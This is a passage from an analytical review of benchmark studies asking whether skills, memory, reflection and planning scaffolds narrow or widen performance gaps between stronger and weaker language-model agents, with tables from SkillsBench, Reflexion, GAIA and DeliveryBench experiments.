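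There is no good reason to drop Flash Lite, a real product that people might well equip with skills. Taken together, the two calculations show that skills brought most of the models somewhat closer together and left the weakest one behind. Each score has a margin of error of up to about six points either way, so a one-point change in the spread would be weak evidence even if every model fit the same pattern.

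The gains look a little like the middle peak that theory allows for. The five models with the highest starting scores gained 12.3 points on average, the next five 18.9 and the last five 16.0. Without Flash Lite, the last group's average gain rises to 19.0, about the same as the middle group's. These results suggest that the strongest models gained least, and that skills stop helping somewhere near Flash Lite's level.

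GPT-5.5 is an exception to even the first half of that reading. It started with the highest score and still gained an average amount, which increased its lead over GPT-5.4 Mini from 21.6 points to 25.9.

### Skills that models write before they start

For three configurations, Li and colleagues also let the model write the skills. In one session, they instructed the model to read the task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with those skills.

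| Model and scaffold | No skills | Own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three models did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 10.8 points without skills and 11.0 with self-written ones, but by only 5.7 with skills written by people. However, each model ran in a different scaffold, and none is weak.

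The comparison says less about self-written memory than it may seem to. IBM's agents wrote their guidelines after attempting tasks and learning the results. These models wrote theirs beforehand, so they could put down only what they already believed. In one task, which involved the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote that the file's measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion. The next session trusted this and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The team later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so even this failure is debatable.)

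The team read a sample of records from Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of 12 cases the agent never opened the skills it had written. That can't explain a fall of 11 points, because unread skills should not change the score. Missing runs could account for at most three points of Gemini's fall. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the attempt before the agent had produced an answer. So the low scores reflect problems with the set-up as well as with what the models wrote.

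Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, avoided some of these problems by having models rewrite skills that people had already written. On 40 SkillsBench tasks, the original skills raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 26.7% to 42.5%. The rate was only 29.2% when GPT-5.5 rewrote the skills as structured lists of instructions, and 32.5% when GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them. A simple program that shortened the skills by keeping only some of the original sentences did not lower the rate (44.2%).

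Rewriting the skills removed most of their benefit whichever model did it, and the stronger model's rewrites were no better here. Xu and Wu suggest that rewriting drops details whose use becomes clear only during the task. GPT-5.5's score fell less than the small model's after the same rewrite, from 64.2% to 55.8%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 can fill in more of what is missing. The small model's drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the study did not test GPT-5.5 without skills, so it can't show whether the skills narrowed the gap.

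### Five hundred skills

In June 2026 a much larger study, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues), seemed to show that skills do narrow gaps. It tested 19 models with and without the relevant skill on about 1,000 tasks, which models had generated from 500 published skills. The researchers work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills.

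The study differs from SkillsBench in two ways that matter for the capability gap. First, the agent is told that a relevant skill is available, so a weak model loses less by failing to look for one. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the answers on two lists of criteria, one for whether the agent achieved the goal and one for whether it followed the skill's instructions. The overall score is the average of the two.

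The second list awards points for information that only the skill contains. In one task, the agent must fix a script that uses outdated commands for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It gets ten points for checking the user's identity with one exact command, which the skill spells out. An agent without the skill is unlikely to earn those points, however capable it is. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement is expected "by construction".

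Most of the gain comes from that list. Opus 4.8's score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0, while its score for achieving the goal rose only from 93.3 to 97.5. The overall gains therefore mainly measure how well each model follows instructions. That ability is useful, but two models can differ in it without differing in what they are able to do.

On the overall score, smaller models gained more in several families. GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points compared with 13.9 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7 compared with 16.2 for Opus 4.8. On goals alone, the smaller models still gained more points, but they started further from 100. Nano and GPT-5.4 each gained just over half of the points they had been missing, while Haiku gained 52% and Opus 63%.

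The paper's broader claim that skills narrow the gap between small and large models in the same family holds only for some pairs. The four pairs below have close equivalents in SkillsBench. The units differ, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| Pair | Gap in SkillsBench | Gap in the June 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 → 6.9 | 7.2 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash Lite | 17.8 → 32.7 | 12.1 → 17.1 |
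| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | −0.6 → 5.4 | 0.7 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (SkillsBench) or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 mini | 21.6 → 25.9 | 4.5 → 3.7 |

The studies agree on all three pairs for which they tested exactly the same models. Skills bring Sonnet closer to Opus but leave Flash Lite further behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also widen the very small lead that DeepSeek's larger model had over its smaller one. Shaposhnikov and colleagues cite the DeepSeek pair as an example of narrowing because the two models end up less than three points apart, but the models started less than one point apart.

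Across all 19 models, the standard deviation of the overall scores rose from 10.5 to 13.9, mostly because two small models from Nvidia's Nemotron family started far below the rest and gained only 5.5 and 8.2 points. Without the Nemotrons, it still rose, from 5.5 to 7.1, because the models just above them also gained less than average. In SkillsBench, by contrast, leaving out the weakest models reverses the result. In both, the largest gains went to models below the very top, here including Sonnet 4.6 (22.1 points) and GLM 5.1 (20.3). Sonnet was also the judge, so its first place is a little suspect.

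The absolute scores may matter more to a buyer than the gap. With skills, GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 at $0.89 per task and Opus 4.8 scored 92.7 at $3.26. Without skills, the two models were about six points apart.

But weakness doesn't explain every small gain. Kimi K2.6 started at 69.0, close to Sonnet 4.6, and improved by only 7.1 points. The team concludes that Kimi relies on its own knowledge and doesn't use the skill properly. In SkillsBench, however, Kimi gained 20.6 points, one of the larger gains in OpenHands, even though it had to find the skills itself. Its gain may have been smaller in the June study because it ran in Claude Code, a scaffold that suited it poorly, or because the scoring penalised it for reaching the goal in its own way.

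## Experiments on reflection and self-correction

Reflection requires a model to find what is wrong with its own attempt, whereas using a supplied skill only requires following it. A model that couldn't do the task may also be unable to find its mistake, so the benefit of reflection depends heavily on whether something outside the model, such as a failed test, shows that the attempt went wrong.

### One reflection with feedback and one without

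Shinn and colleagues give the record of a Reflexion agent with the task of examining a mug under a desk lamp.

1. Attempt: The agent searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, where there is also a lamp. It takes the mug and goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There isn't one, but it tries twice to switch one on.
2. Feedback: The scaffold marks the attempt as a failure.
3. Written reflection: The model writes that it should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time.
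4. New attempt: The scaffold resets the room. The agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis is only half right. The location of the lamp was useful, but the order didn't matter, since the agent took the mug first on the second attempt too.

An invented example shows how self-correction can fail without feedback. Tickets cost $12, children pay half, and a model has to work out the total for two adults and three children. It correctly answers $42. The scaffold then prompts it to review the answer and report any serious problems. The model treats this prompt as evidence of an error, applies the child discount to the whole group, and changes its answer to $30. The set-up includes no check that could have confirmed the first answer.

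Researchers call this second kind intrinsic self-correction.

### Early results with feedback

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. The much weaker StarChat-beta stayed at 26%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger models.

Their results on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, don't rise steadily with model ability. In this test, the scaffold showed the agent after each attempt whether its answer was correct.

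| Model | Given the source text | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 60 → 77 | 30 → 55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 → 71 | 26 → 38 |
| GPT-4 | 68 → 80 | 39 → 51 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo shrank from 11 points to 9 in one set-up and stayed at 13 in the other. Text-davinci-003, whose starting score was between theirs, gained the most. It seems that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit from Reflexion, but that more ability above this level didn't bring larger gains.

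The quality of the feedback mattered too. In the programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another set of problems. On MBPP, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the effects of reflection and running tests separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% at baseline, 52% when it reflected without running tests, 60% when it ran tests without reflecting, and 68% with both. The two changes from baseline are only four problems each, so this is weak evidence that reflection needs the tests to help.

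### Early results without feedback

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on five of seven tasks. This is weaker evidence that reflection favours strong models than it seems, because the scores on three of those five tasks come from judges who chose between a model's first draft and its own revision, which doesn't measure the gap between models. On code optimisation, which has an objective measure, GPT-3.5 rose from 14.8% to 23.0% and GPT-4 from 27.3% to 36.0%, so the gap barely changed.

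On grade-school mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The weaker Vicuna-13B could hardly use the method. Even when it received correct feedback, it often repeated its first output or made up a conversation instead of revising.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested how much of the reported success depended on access to the right answers. These are its results on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

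| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8 | 82.0 | 6.2 |
| After two rounds without feedback | 41.8 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
| With the right answers as feedback | 89.7 | 85.5 | −4.2 |

Depending on the feedback, self-correction either multiplied the gap by six or reversed it. With the right answers available, the scaffold stops as soon as the model is correct, so the model can't spoil a success. It also learns which options are wrong, which helps even a model that guesses. Without them, GPT-3.5 often switched to a wrong option that seemed relevant. (GPT-3.5 answered all 1,221 questions and GPT-4 only 200, so the leads are approximate.)

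On mathematics, self-correction without feedback narrowed the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but only because GPT-4's score fell by 6.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about one. Llama-2, the weakest of the four models in the study, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Huang and colleagues also attribute one of Self-Refine's largest gains to instructions that were clearer for the revision than for the first draft. The task was to write a text that includes a long list of given words. When the instructions were clear from the start, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

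### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with five more recent models. The table gives accuracy before and after self-correction without feedback. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of initially correct exam answers that the model kept.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Open-ended reasoning | Expert exam | Right exam answers kept |
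|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 37% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 73% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.)

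Solving the logic puzzles means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and no model changed more than a few of its right answers to wrong ones. Mistral improved the most, and its gap to Haiku fell from 41 points to 29. But Haiku's failures fell by 74% and Mistral's by only 46%, so Mistral went from failing 2.7 times as often as Haiku to failing 5.5 times as often.

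On the exam, DeepSeek and Flash Lite, in the middle of the range, gained the most, and only their gains were statistically significant. Gemini Pro gained the least. Of the two explanations Stav and colleagues suggest, the better fit is that a strong model may already check its work while it reasons towards its first answer. The other, that Gemini Pro had little room to improve, can't be the reason here because it failed two-thirds of the questions.

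The exam gains are also poor evidence that the models can spot their own errors. Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers and still improved, because 89% of its answers were wrong to begin with. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that is right one time in ten might gain by changing its answers at random. A stronger model has more right answers to lose. If Gemini Pro had also abandoned 77% of its right answers, its score would have fallen from 34% to about 18%.

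Revising too often also hurt Haiku in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell by a tenth. In Wordle, Mistral almost never won with or without self-correction. The study doesn't include newer models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which may judge their own answers better.

### Reflections from a trained module

A model that reflects on its own failures often writes much the same thing each time. In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make the reflections more varied. They had GPT-4o-mini list likely mistakes, with examples of faulty code, for about 8,000 programming problems, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the lists. Before each attempt, the trained copy writes a reflection, which the scaffold adds to the agent's own. The agent's weights don't change.

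These are the percentages of HumanEval problems solved, with up to five attempts for the two reflection methods.

| Model | No reflection | Reflexion | With ParamMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.5 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.9 | 88.4 | 93.9 |

With Reflexion, the middle-sized models gained 17 to 18 points, while the smallest and largest each gained less than 10. ParamMem helped the smallest model far more than Reflexion did. The gap between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-1.5B was 39 points without reflection, 41 with Reflexion and 26 with ParamMem. In log-odds, Reflexion widened the gap from 1.8 to 2.2, and ParamMem left it unchanged. The gap in points followed the same pattern on HotpotQA, at 26 without reflection, 32 with Reflexion and 19 with ParamMem.

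Yao and colleagues credit the variety of the reflections, but the model that writes the module's training examples probably matters too. With examples written by GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11 more HumanEval problems than with Reflexion, but with examples it wrote itself, it solved only three more. The choice of model made less difference on HotpotQA.

The module also receives only the task, not the failed attempt, so its output is closer to a list of common pitfalls than to a diagnosis. This makes ParamMem partly supplied memory, which may be why it helps the smallest model.

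### Scaffolds that check actions

Some of what researchers call reflection involves very little self-criticism. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) added memory and "self-reflection" separately to an agent that does school science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text world. The agent combines a fast model that proposes actions with a slower planner.

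| Scaffold | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.7 | 24.0% |
| With memory | 53.8 | 26.9% |
| With reflection | 64.3 | 41.3% |
| With both | 64.6 | 43.2% |

Reflection added almost 13 points and memory only two. The reflection module has two parts, a filter and a critic. The filter checks each proposed action against the list of currently possible actions, and repairs or discards those that aren't on it. The critic is a model that suggests new actions when the agent gets stuck. With reflection alone, the module discarded about 20 actions per episode and called the critic 1.4 times, so most of the benefit probably came from the filter. Raising the limit on critic calls from three to six cut the score to 53.0, almost back to the baseline.

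The study used only one combination of models, so it can't show whether the filter narrows or widens the capability gap between models. A stronger model would presumably propose fewer impossible actions and gain less from the filter.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, built a similar kind of help for Qwen3-8B on AppWorld. The same model plays three roles:

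- The summariser shortens a long history but copies login tokens and the apps' replies word for word.
- The main agent reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code.
- The corrector revises that code using the apps' documentation and the latest error message. It doesn't see the history, so the agent's earlier confusion can't mislead it.

The scaffold raised the score from 5.4% to 8.9% (from 9 to 15 of 168 tasks), and all the extra successes were on easy tasks. With a compressed version of the model, the score rose from 3.0% to 5.9%, and the corrector alone reached 4.8%. The compressed model's failures from wrong command arguments fell from 29 to 15, while its planning failures rose from 43 to 54 because the scaffold removed errors that had been hiding them.

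No larger model received the scaffold, although the subtitle refers to closing the gap between small and large agents. The larger models' scores come from the original AppWorld paper, in which DeepSeek-Coder 33B reached 7.1% and GPT-4o 48.8%. The small model's lead over DeepSeek-Coder is three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

McClendon and colleagues' baseline is also oddly low. In Cao and colleagues' study of ReMe, Qwen3-8B completed 15.0% of AppWorld tasks without memory. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference to ReMe's use of four attempts per task, but 15.0% is the average for a single attempt. Their agent was limited to 12,000 tokens of context, so the scaffold may have partly compensated for that limit.

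### Reflection compared with memory

When good outside feedback is available, reflection affects capability gaps much as memory does. Mid-capability models often gain the most from reflections they write themselves, while very weak models gain little. Reflections from a better author can bring the very weak models closer to the stronger ones.

Without feedback, the model's ability to spot its own errors matters much more. A stored lesson may be irrelevant to a task that the model can already do, but a model asked to review a right answer may change it to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues' results and the exam results suggest that stronger models usually keep a larger share of their right answers, which favours them, although they also have more to lose. Weak models are worst at spotting errors, so an outside check that does this for them should narrow gaps more reliably than self-criticism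 does.

### Does reflection only buy extra attempts?

Extra attempts can narrow a gap without any reflection. In the earlier example of two models that complete 40% and 80% of tasks, three attempts each would shrink the gap from 40 points to 21 if a perfect checker picked out any success. Real agents also benefit from extra attempts. In the ReMe study, Qwen3-8B's score rises from 15.0% to 32.9% when one success in four attempts is enough.

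In the household tasks, Shinn and colleagues gave their baseline agent the same retries without reflection. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the Reflexion agent kept improving over 12 trials and completed 130 of 134 tasks. This is good evidence that the reflections helped, though writing them used extra tokens. On HotpotQA, plain retries solved none of the questions that the agents had failed the first time, which is surprising because the scaffold left some randomness in the models' answers.

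When no checker is available, the natural alternative to self-correction is a majority vote among separate answers. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's solutions to mathematics problems. With nine responses each, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. Self-Refine did better in its own test, where people preferred ChatGPT's revised output to all four of its separate drafts. But four rounds of criticism and revision can take eight model calls on top of the first draft, so the two methods didn't use equal compute.

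ParamMem has no such baseline, and its token use differs by model. The scaffold stops after a success, so models that fail more get more attempts. On HumanEval, Qwen2-1.5B used 33 times as many prompt tokens with ParamMem as without reflection, and Llama-3.1-70B used 12 times as many. The smaller model's extra attempts could therefore explain some of the narrowing. None of these comparisons with plain retries or voting reports results for a weak and a strong model side by side, so it is unclear which gains more from the reflection itself.

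## Experiments that run the same scaffolds on several models

A scaffold that adds ten points to every model leaves the gaps between them as they were. To change a gap, it has to help some models more than others, and the way to find out is a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Each score then has five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + chance

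The model effect is the difference between a model's average score over all scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is calculated the same way from a scaffold's average over all models. The interaction is what a particular pairing gains or loses beyond those two effects. Apart from chance, only the interaction changes the gap between models from one scaffold to another. Researchers can't separate the interaction from chance without repeated runs, so *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, treats variation between runs as a separate component.

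### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace registered his predictions before he collected any data. He ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished.

- In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting.
- In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, after which the planner revises the plan.
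- In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes one detailed plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt containing that plan does the work.

The same model plays every role. Nothing carries over from one question to the next, so the study tests planning structure, not lasting memory.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. He measured this dependence as the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds. These are the differences, in points, for the three Anthropic models from weakest to strongest.

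| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The predicted decline appeared at Level 1 but not at Level 2. The Level 2 intervals overlap heavily (17 to 36 points for Haiku, 21 to 36 for Opus), so the study doesn't show that Opus is the most sensitive of the three models. Starace suggests that poor scaffolds may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or that Opus may have had little room to vary at Level 1, where it scored over 80% in every scaffold.

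The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone would make three equally good scaffolds seem to differ by a few points. Opus's 3-point difference at Level 1 could easily be due to chance.

### One planning scaffold narrows the range and the other widens it

Even if two models are equally sensitive to the choice of scaffold, the gap between them can change a great deal from one scaffold to another, because their best and worst scaffolds may differ. These are the Level 2 scores.

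| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Best minus worst | 45.0 | 33.0 | 61.5 |

An interaction is the difference between a model's score in a scaffold and the score predicted from the model's and scaffold's averages. For example, Haiku averages 35.5%, and the planner-then-executor scaffold averages 3 points above the overall average, so without an interaction Haiku would score about 38.5% in that scaffold. It scores 24.5%, so the interaction is −14 points.

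Compared with ReAct, the scaffold with a rater narrows the range across the five models from 45 points to 33, and the one without a rater widens it to over 61. But even with the rater, the gap between some pairs of models widens. Opus's lead over Haiku grows from 24 points to 33, because Haiku gains 19 points and Opus gains 28. From the lowest ReAct score to the highest, the models gain 19, 22, 28, 6 and, for GPT-5.5, less than 2 points with this scaffold, another case where models in the middle benefit most. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, but that explains only part of its small gain, since the scaffold removed 63% of Opus's failures and only 6% of GPT-5.5's.

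At Level 1, adding a rater narrowed Haiku's gap to Opus from 37 points to 32. The single fixed plan cut Haiku's score from 45.9% to 23.4% and left Opus's almost unchanged.

A likely reason for Haiku's losses is that it has to write the whole plan before looking anything up and, without a rater, gets no second chance if the plan is wrong. Starace didn't test this explanation, but the comparison between the two planning scaffolds is the cleanest in the study because they use the same tools. At Level 2, Haiku scores 26 points higher with the rater, Sonnet and Opus score about the same, and Gemini scores 11 points lower. Gemini therefore leads Haiku by 24.5 points with the rater and 61.5 without it.

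Both planning scaffolds outperform ReAct without requiring more output. At Level 2, the models wrote an average of about 3,000 output tokens per attempt with each planning scaffold and 4,800 with ReAct. They also recovered from failed tool calls more often with the planning scaffolds. When a call failed, the final answer was still correct in 57% of attempts with a rater, 51% with a single plan and 38% with ReAct.

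### The interaction test

Starace's regression fitted the data better with interaction terms than without them. There are eight of these terms, so the statistic comparing the two fits would be around 8 if the scaffolds affected all models equally, but it was 122.

The table shows each model's odds of success in the planning scaffolds divided by its odds in ReAct, with both levels combined. These ratios are calculated from the coefficients he reports.

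| Model | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In log-odds, both planning scaffolds widen Opus's lead over Haiku and help Opus catch up with GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the benefit of a rater depends on the model's family, because all three Anthropic models gained clearly from it at Level 2 and the Google and OpenAI models did not. But only two models came from outside Anthropic, and both are strong, so the effect of family is hard to separate from the effect of strength.

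### Provider errors, different tools and no reasoning

The scores and regression factors given so far come from what Starace calls the robust slice of his data, which leaves out 314 attempts. The token counts and recovery rates include those attempts. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the company's own client software did not recognise. The resulting failures affected only Anthropic's models on the two planning scaffolds. On those scaffolds, they affected about a sixth of Opus's Level 2 attempts with a rater.

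If those attempts count as wrong answers, the differences between the best and worst scaffolds become 23, 7 and 13 points at Level 1 and 20, 10 and 14 at Level 2, so Sonnet is the least sensitive to the scaffold at both levels. A rater then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 for both Haiku and Opus, so Opus no longer gains more from it. A single fixed plan still hurts Haiku's performance.

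Both ways of handling the errors bias the results. Counting them as failures seems wrong because a fault at the provider isn't evidence about the scaffold. Leaving them out makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, because the affected attempts were probably long ones on hard questions: the errors arose after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long context. Opus's real gain from a rater at Level 2 is probably between 14 points (errors counted as failures) and 28 points (errors left out).

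The baseline, ReAct, used a web browser, while the planning scaffolds used a search tool and a text editor, so their gains over ReAct could reflect the different tools as well as the planning. Anthropic's models may have been bad at using that browser, which would also produce the pattern across model families.

Finally, Starace had planned to use the models' built-in reasoning modes but switched them off because of unpredictable costs. A written plan may provide some of the same benefit as built-in reasoning. If so, the gains could be smaller when people use the models as they normally do, with reasoning on.

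### A delivery courier with exchangeable parts

In AgentSpec, Chen and colleagues vary the memory too, swapping it and the reasoning and reflection modules in and out of the loop described at the start. Their main test is DeliveryBench, in which an agent spends an hour as a food courier in a simulated city. It chooses orders, rides a scooter that needs charging, and packs hot and cold food separately. The score is hourly profit, averaged over three runs.

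The basic agent's memory holds only its most recent steps. One replacement for this memory, MemoryBank, keeps the raw records, summaries of them, and general insights. After a delivery that ended with the scooter at 12% battery, MemoryBank stored a rule to accept an order only if the scooter had enough range for the whole trip plus 300 metres. With that rule in its prompt, the agent went to charge the scooter before taking another order.

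Chen and colleagues report that with GPT-5 mini, MemoryBank raised a ReAct agent's profit from 8.54 to 30.67, but their appendix shows a drop from 12.64 with the basic memory to 7.49 with MemoryBank. All twelve profits in the GPT-5 mini table are also identical to those of Qwen3.5-9B. Someone probably pasted in the wrong column, so the GPT-5 mini results can't show whether scaffolding narrows or widens the gap.

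The other models' results can. The table below shows the hourly profit of the basic agent, the average over eleven configurations that add something to it, and the best of the twelve. (The larger Qwen models and the 9B version ran with their reasoning mode on, where the study tested both settings.)

| Model | Basic agent | Average with additions | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
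| GPT-5 | 21.5 | 39.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 13.8 | 25.3 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.7 | 25.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −2.9 | −7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −8.5 | −9.5 | −4.7 |

Chen and colleagues' claim that scaffolding narrows the gap holds for only some pairs of models. When each model uses its best configuration, Qwen3.5-27B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B falls from 21.8 to 10.7, but GPT-5's lead over Qwen3.5-9B grows from 14.4 to 31.2. Qwen3.5-9B in its best configuration overtakes the basic GPT-5 agent, but this again compares a scaffolded weaker model with a bare stronger one. GPT-5 gained the most from scaffolding in absolute terms. The two smallest models made no profit in any configuration.

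Even the narrowing between the two Qwen models depends on the baseline. The 27B model does oddly well with the basic agent, earning twice as much as the 397B model. If the baseline is instead a ReAct agent with the same simple memory, the 27B model leads by only 5.9, and the best configurations widen that lead.

### Memory and debate pull in opposite directions

Chen and colleagues also ran the ReAct agent with five other memory systems, which makes it possible to look at the effect of memory alone. GPT-5 gained 15.2 on average from them. The average changes for the four smaller Qwen models were +8.1 (27B), +1.4 (9B), +1.0 (2B) and −4.8 (0.8B), the order one would expect if memory helps more capable models more. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash don't fit this pattern, since both did worse on average with these memory systems.

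Debate and memory had opposite effects on the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B. In debate, several copies of the model argue over the next action before the agent takes it.

| Configuration | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, simple memory | 30.4 | 12.6 | 17.8 |
| ReAct, MemoryBank | 44.5 | 7.5 | 37.0 |
| ReAct, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 53.2 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| ReAct with Self-Refine | 32.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
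| ReAct with Reflexion | 40.5 | 14.7 | 25.9 |
| Debate, simple memory | 31.1 | 24.0 | 7.1 |

All five new memory scaffolds widened this gap, while debate, in which a model argues with itself, cut it by more than half. Debate nearly doubled Qwen3.5-9B's profit but barely raised GPT-5's. It also multiplied Qwen3.5-9B's output by about 23 and GPT-5's by about 6, so some of the narrowing may come from the extra computation.

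The two kinds of reflection also differ. Self-Refine reviews each action before the agent takes it, so it can catch badly formed commands. For example, one agent kept failing to pack its orders because it put everything into one complicated instruction. After the critic suggested looking inside the bag first, the agent packed the orders one at a time. GPT-5 presumably makes fewer such mistakes. Reflexion, which draws lessons from whole failed episodes, helped GPT-5 more.

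Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-397B with its reasoning mode switched off, which makes the model weaker. With ReAct, reasoning raised hourly profit by 17.5. It raised profit by only 3.2 with debate and 5.7 with Reflexion, so these two methods seem to replace part of what built-in reasoning provides. This makes the missing reasoning modes in Starace's study a more serious concern. Three memory systems reduced the gain from reasoning, and two increased it.

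A smaller experiment suggests that the benefit of notes also depends on what a model has practised. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on the courier task, one of which summarised its history every eight actions during training. The version trained without summaries earned 5.8 as a basic agent and 5.0 in a ReAct agent with Dynamic Cheatsheet, while the version trained with them went from 5.5 to 8.3. The difference between the versions comes from training, which changes the weights, and not from the scaffold. Still, it offers a reason why two equally capable models might benefit very differently from the same memory.

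The other environments are too small to support strong conclusions, but they show how a starting score near zero can determine whether the gap narrows or widens. In MiniGrid, a set of ten grid puzzles, moving from the basic agent to ReAct changed the success rates of the four smaller Qwen models from 40%, 0%, 10% and 10% to 50%, 40%, 40% and 40%, so most of the gap closed. On household tasks from the ALFRED benchmark, all four models scored zero as basic agents but 40%, 50%, 20% and 0% with ReAct, so a gap appeared where the basic agents' scores had shown none.

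### How much of the variation is due to the scaffold?

Some crossed studies find that the scaffold hardly matters. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues tested five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks in IBM's Exgentic benchmark. The model explained more of the variation than the architecture did, although the architecture still made a difference for a given model. A blog post, *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), attributes 28.2% of the variation to the model and 0.6% to the scaffold, but these exact figures are second-hand and may be inaccurate.

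Other studies find that scaffolds have large effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran three models in seven scaffolds on software repairs and found that the same model's success rate varied substantially between scaffolds. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

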